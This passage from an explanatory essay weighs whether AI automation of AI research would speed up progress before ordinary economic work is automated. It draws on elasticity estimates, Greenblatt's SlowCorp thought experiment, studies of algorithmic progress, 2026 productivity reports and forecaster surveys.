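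Erdil and Barnett's other main argument is that AI researchers would run short of computing power for experiments. Epoch AI's earlier work found that software improvement was about as likely as not to become self-accelerating if research effort was the only input. In practice, researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Erdil and Barnett note that, of the software fields Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental computing and the fastest progress, each at a rate of around three- to fourfold a year. They admit that this isn't enough to tell how well more researchers could make up for fewer experiments.

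That depends on the elasticity of substitution. Erdil and Barnett borrow a value of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and calculate that the acceleration would then fade before software became ten times as efficient. At that value, unlimited research labour could speed up software progress only about fivefold, by the previous section's ceiling formula with equal weights, so Forethought's median of 8 would be impossible. Forethought assumes an elasticity of 1, which implies no ceiling.

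Nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure it, but their results were inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 R&D computing power for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. AI companies evidently value experiments, but this doesn't show how much researchers could learn from the same number of experiments if they were cleverer.

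Erdil and Barnett add that people have already automated much of the programming and laboratory work in research without any explosion of progress. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If ideas have become harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues argue, better tools may have prevented a slowdown.

They expect a "general automation explosion", in which AI takes over one kind of work after another across the economy, mainly because developers use more computing power. The larger economy would pay for more machines and allow more learning from production, and growth might eventually reach ten times its present rate. Even then, they expect AI to speed up science mainly through work such as building the infrastructure that experiments need.

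### A company of slower researchers

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, offer a thought experiment, mainly Ryan Greenblatt's, that challenges the idea of a low ceiling. It compares three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing power:

| Company | Staff | Time available | Ability of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | 1 week | Nobody better than today's median |
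| NormalCorp | 4,000 | 1 year | Like a leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | Everybody world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who each do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. He argues that if losing that much labour makes a company ten times slower, gaining at least as much should make it at least ten times faster. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would be 20 times faster.

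Anyone who expects automation to bring only a small speed-up therefore has to explain why research labour stops being useful at roughly the level human companies have reached. Aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people could wrongly conclude, like the lone, slow researcher in the previous section, that faster researchers would hardly help. Greenblatt suggests that people might be making the same mistake.

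Greenblatt discusses several reasons the two steps might differ. Adding staff helps less and less as teams grow, so he made AutomatedCorp's workforce 50 times as large as NormalCorp's, but NormalCorp's only 5 times as large as SlowCorp's. People also need a few days to get started, so a one-week limit makes SlowCorp look worse than slower thinking alone would. And having a few exceptional researchers may matter more than raising everyone else to their level.

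The most serious difficulty is that a company chooses its staff to suit its computing power. Greenblatt compares research to growing wheat, where cutting a farm's water to a hundredth of the usual amount would destroy most of the crop, but multiplying it by a hundred would add little. He doubts that this matters much for AI, because researchers have kept making progress while their computing power has grown by a factor of more than ten million since 2012.

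However, the largest AI models have also grown enormously since 2012. If researchers learn mainly from experiments close to the size of those models, the number of useful experiments may have grown much less than computing power. AI researchers say they want more computing power, whereas SlowCorp's staff would barely have time to use what they had. This suggests that experiments are closer to being the main limit at real companies than at SlowCorp. The thought experiment is a good reason to doubt a ceiling of two or three times, but the 10 and the 20 are guesses.

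### Who drives progress in AI

AI could be a field in which professional researchers matter unusually much. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compared about five decades of AI papers, patents and test results with the growth of American computing power and the number of computer scientists and systems analysts. They used this equation:

AI progress = constant × (computing power)^0.2 × (labour)^0.8

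With these exponents, ten times as much labour produces 6.3 times as much progress, while ten times as much computing power produces only 1.6 times as much. Douglas and Verstyuk nevertheless conclude that computing power has been the main driver of progress in AI, because it grew so much faster than labour. The accounting and counterfactual questions again have different answers, because computing power explains most of the past progress even though increasing labour would have helped more than increasing computing power by the same percentage.

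The 0.8 is the share of income that goes to staff in the American scientific research services industry, so applying it to AI assumes that AI research divides its income in the same way. AI companies spend heavily on chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay accounts for about a third of the cost of training a model. With an exponent of one third, ten times as much labour would produce only 2.2 times as much progress. Many systems analysts also do ordinary engineering, so Douglas and Verstyuk's "labour" includes much of the wider population.

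Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked at particular inventions instead. An earlier study had estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without various improvements to see how much computing power each one saved. Most saved less than half. Combining the changes made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7 times.

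They then found that the value of the biggest invention, the Transformer, depended on scale. Google researchers published this design for language models in 2017, and it replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the study's experiments, the Transformer's advantage in efficiency rose from 7.9 times to 29 times as the models got better. The estimated advantage was about 77 times at the scale of the largest models of 2017. The second invention that helped more at larger scale was a better rule for dividing computing power between a model's size and the amount of text used to train it, which DeepMind published in 2022.

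These two changes together account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct (measured in logarithms, so that each doubling counts equally). That estimate depends on extrapolating from models with fewer than 30 million parameters to vastly larger ones. If it is right, two inventions by professional researchers mattered far more than the many small improvements that Robin Hanson emphasises. But the value of those inventions depended on chip makers and on the investors and customers who paid for the chips.

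This result matters for Forethought's model, which holds computing power fixed. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at small scales, all the improvements together produce less than a 100-fold gain. In logarithms, that is at most 46% of the 22,000-fold gain. Forethought assumed that 56% of the returns to research would remain without larger hardware. Using 46% instead lowers r from 1.2 to just below 1. But Whitfill has argued that the 22,000-fold figure may be about ten times too high, and correcting for that would put r at almost 1.3. Future researchers would also have far more computing power than these experiments used, even if computing power stopped growing. Forethought's estimate remains plausible, but it is too close to 1 to support confidence about which side of 1 the true value falls on.

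Users contribute to AI progress too, though nobody has measured how much. They help pay for chips and data, and they discover which tasks a system can and can't do. An insurance clerk may notice that an AI system misreads one kind of claim, an error its developers would never find with a standard test. This is an example of what von Hippel calls "sticky" information. AI researchers could make training more efficient without such information, but they would find it harder to make a system good at insurance. Researchers' share of progress therefore seems high for AI's core algorithms and lower for making them useful in a particular trade.

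### What AI had done for research by 2026

AI was already doing a lot of programming by 2026, which provides the first evidence about faster research labour. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Favaro and Clark of Anthropic reported that engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The technical report for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model put the gain in staff productivity at about four times. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. All the productivity figures come from people judging their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues find the upward trend clearer than the size of the gains.

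The increase in finished work seems to be much smaller. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. In a model that multiplies coding by the other work behind a release, 2.8 times as much coding would produce 1.3 times as many releases if coding had an exponent of about a quarter. People still have to decide what to build, test it and fix what goes wrong. Teams may reorganise this work over time, so the gap could narrow.

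Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how close AI research is to accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They measure AI capability with an index from Epoch AI, and multiply three quantities:

strength of the feedback = return to research × gain in research productivity per point × points gained from better algorithms

They estimate the first at 1 and the last at 6.5, so progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Based on engineers' reports, they estimate that each point has actually raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived.

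The strength of the feedback is then 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. A 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI systems better at research, which eventually leads to another 0.6% improvement, then about 0.3%, and so on. Including the original 1%, the total is roughly 2.4%. So even feedback too weak to sustain itself could more than double the long-run effect of each human discovery, if the estimate is right and stays constant.

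The gain per point may not stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues say it has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But the calculation uses engineers' own estimates of their productivity, which would be too high if much of the extra code never led to better AI.

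They also warn that progress could come in spurts. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train an AI system, and AI researchers make one of them ten times as efficient. The total falls only from 100 units to 55, and further improvements to that process can remove at most another 5. Some improvements also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses chips at 50% of their capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI systems seem likely to help most where they can check results with little effort. By 2026, AI systems generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but still did badly on complicated debugging.

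### From faster AI research to the rest of the economy

Even if AI research accelerated greatly, other work might not speed up as much. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. If AI systems became much better at optimising code but no better at running a hospital, AI research could accelerate while the economy hardly changed. They cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

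Forecasters disagree about this step more than about AI research. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions (METR 2025). They estimated the chance that, before 2029, AI would make as much progress in some two-year period as in the six years from 2018 to 2024, measured in effective computing power. The specialists' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

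The two groups nearly agreed when METR asked them to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians were then 20.5% and 18%. But they remained far apart on four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' median probability for each event was above 18%, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast didn't close the gap. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human decisions to limit the effects.

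The survey had only 18 participants, so the medians could easily change in a larger one. Still, the pattern suggests that evidence about AI research alone isn't enough to predict what happens to the economy.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives newer forecasts that bear on the order of automation. Its experts expect that by 2030, AI will have an 80% success rate on tasks in METR's test that take a person eight hours. Their median date for AI that can do almost all economically useful non-physical work is 2050, if it arrives this century. METR's test consists mostly of software tasks, so AI could become very useful for AI research long before it can do most office jobs. That fits Forethought's order better than Erdil and Barnett's, although completing a day's task is much easier than running a whole research project.

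Noah Smith's idea that AI could pick up factory workers' unspoken know-how suggests another route to faster progress. A company with 50 plants that make the same ceramic part, for example, could improve its process without involving a research department. An AI system could record the temperature, humidity and faults in every batch, try slightly different firing times in different plants, and send the best setting to all of them the next day.

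If this worked, it would matter most when researchers and factories limit each other. It would also mean that Erdil and Barnett were right about where growth comes from, even if AI had not yet replaced many workers. But failed trials would ruin real products, and sensors may miss what an experienced worker notices. Smith describes a plausible mechanism but doesn't estimate how large its effect would be.

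Success would also be hard to see in research statistics. The OECD doesn't count routine adjustments to a process as R&D, so a system that made thousands of them could speed up technological progress while lowering the measured research share.

### Observations that would separate the two forecasts

The two forecasts agree about a good deal, including that AI will eventually do most work and that growth could then become very fast. They differ on what should happen before that:

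| What to observe | If AI research goes first | If ordinary work goes first |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress when computing power grows slowly | Stays fast or accelerates | Slows down soon |
| Effect of adding more AI researchers | Large gains continue | Researchers mostly wait for experiments |
| Jobs that AI takes over early | AI research, while most office jobs remain | Many ordinary jobs, before research |
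| How AI companies use scarce computing power | Much of it goes to their own AI researchers | Most of it goes to customers |
| First signs of much faster growth | After a jump in AI capability | During a long spread of automation |
| Main source of faster science | Better AI researchers | More equipment, infrastructure and production experience |

The first two observations would be the most informative, because they test whether experiments limit AI research. AI companies could make them sooner by giving similar teams different amounts of AI labour and computing power, as Cunningham and colleagues propose, though these trials would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

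More code written by AI would fit either forecast, and so would another few years of ordinary productivity growth.
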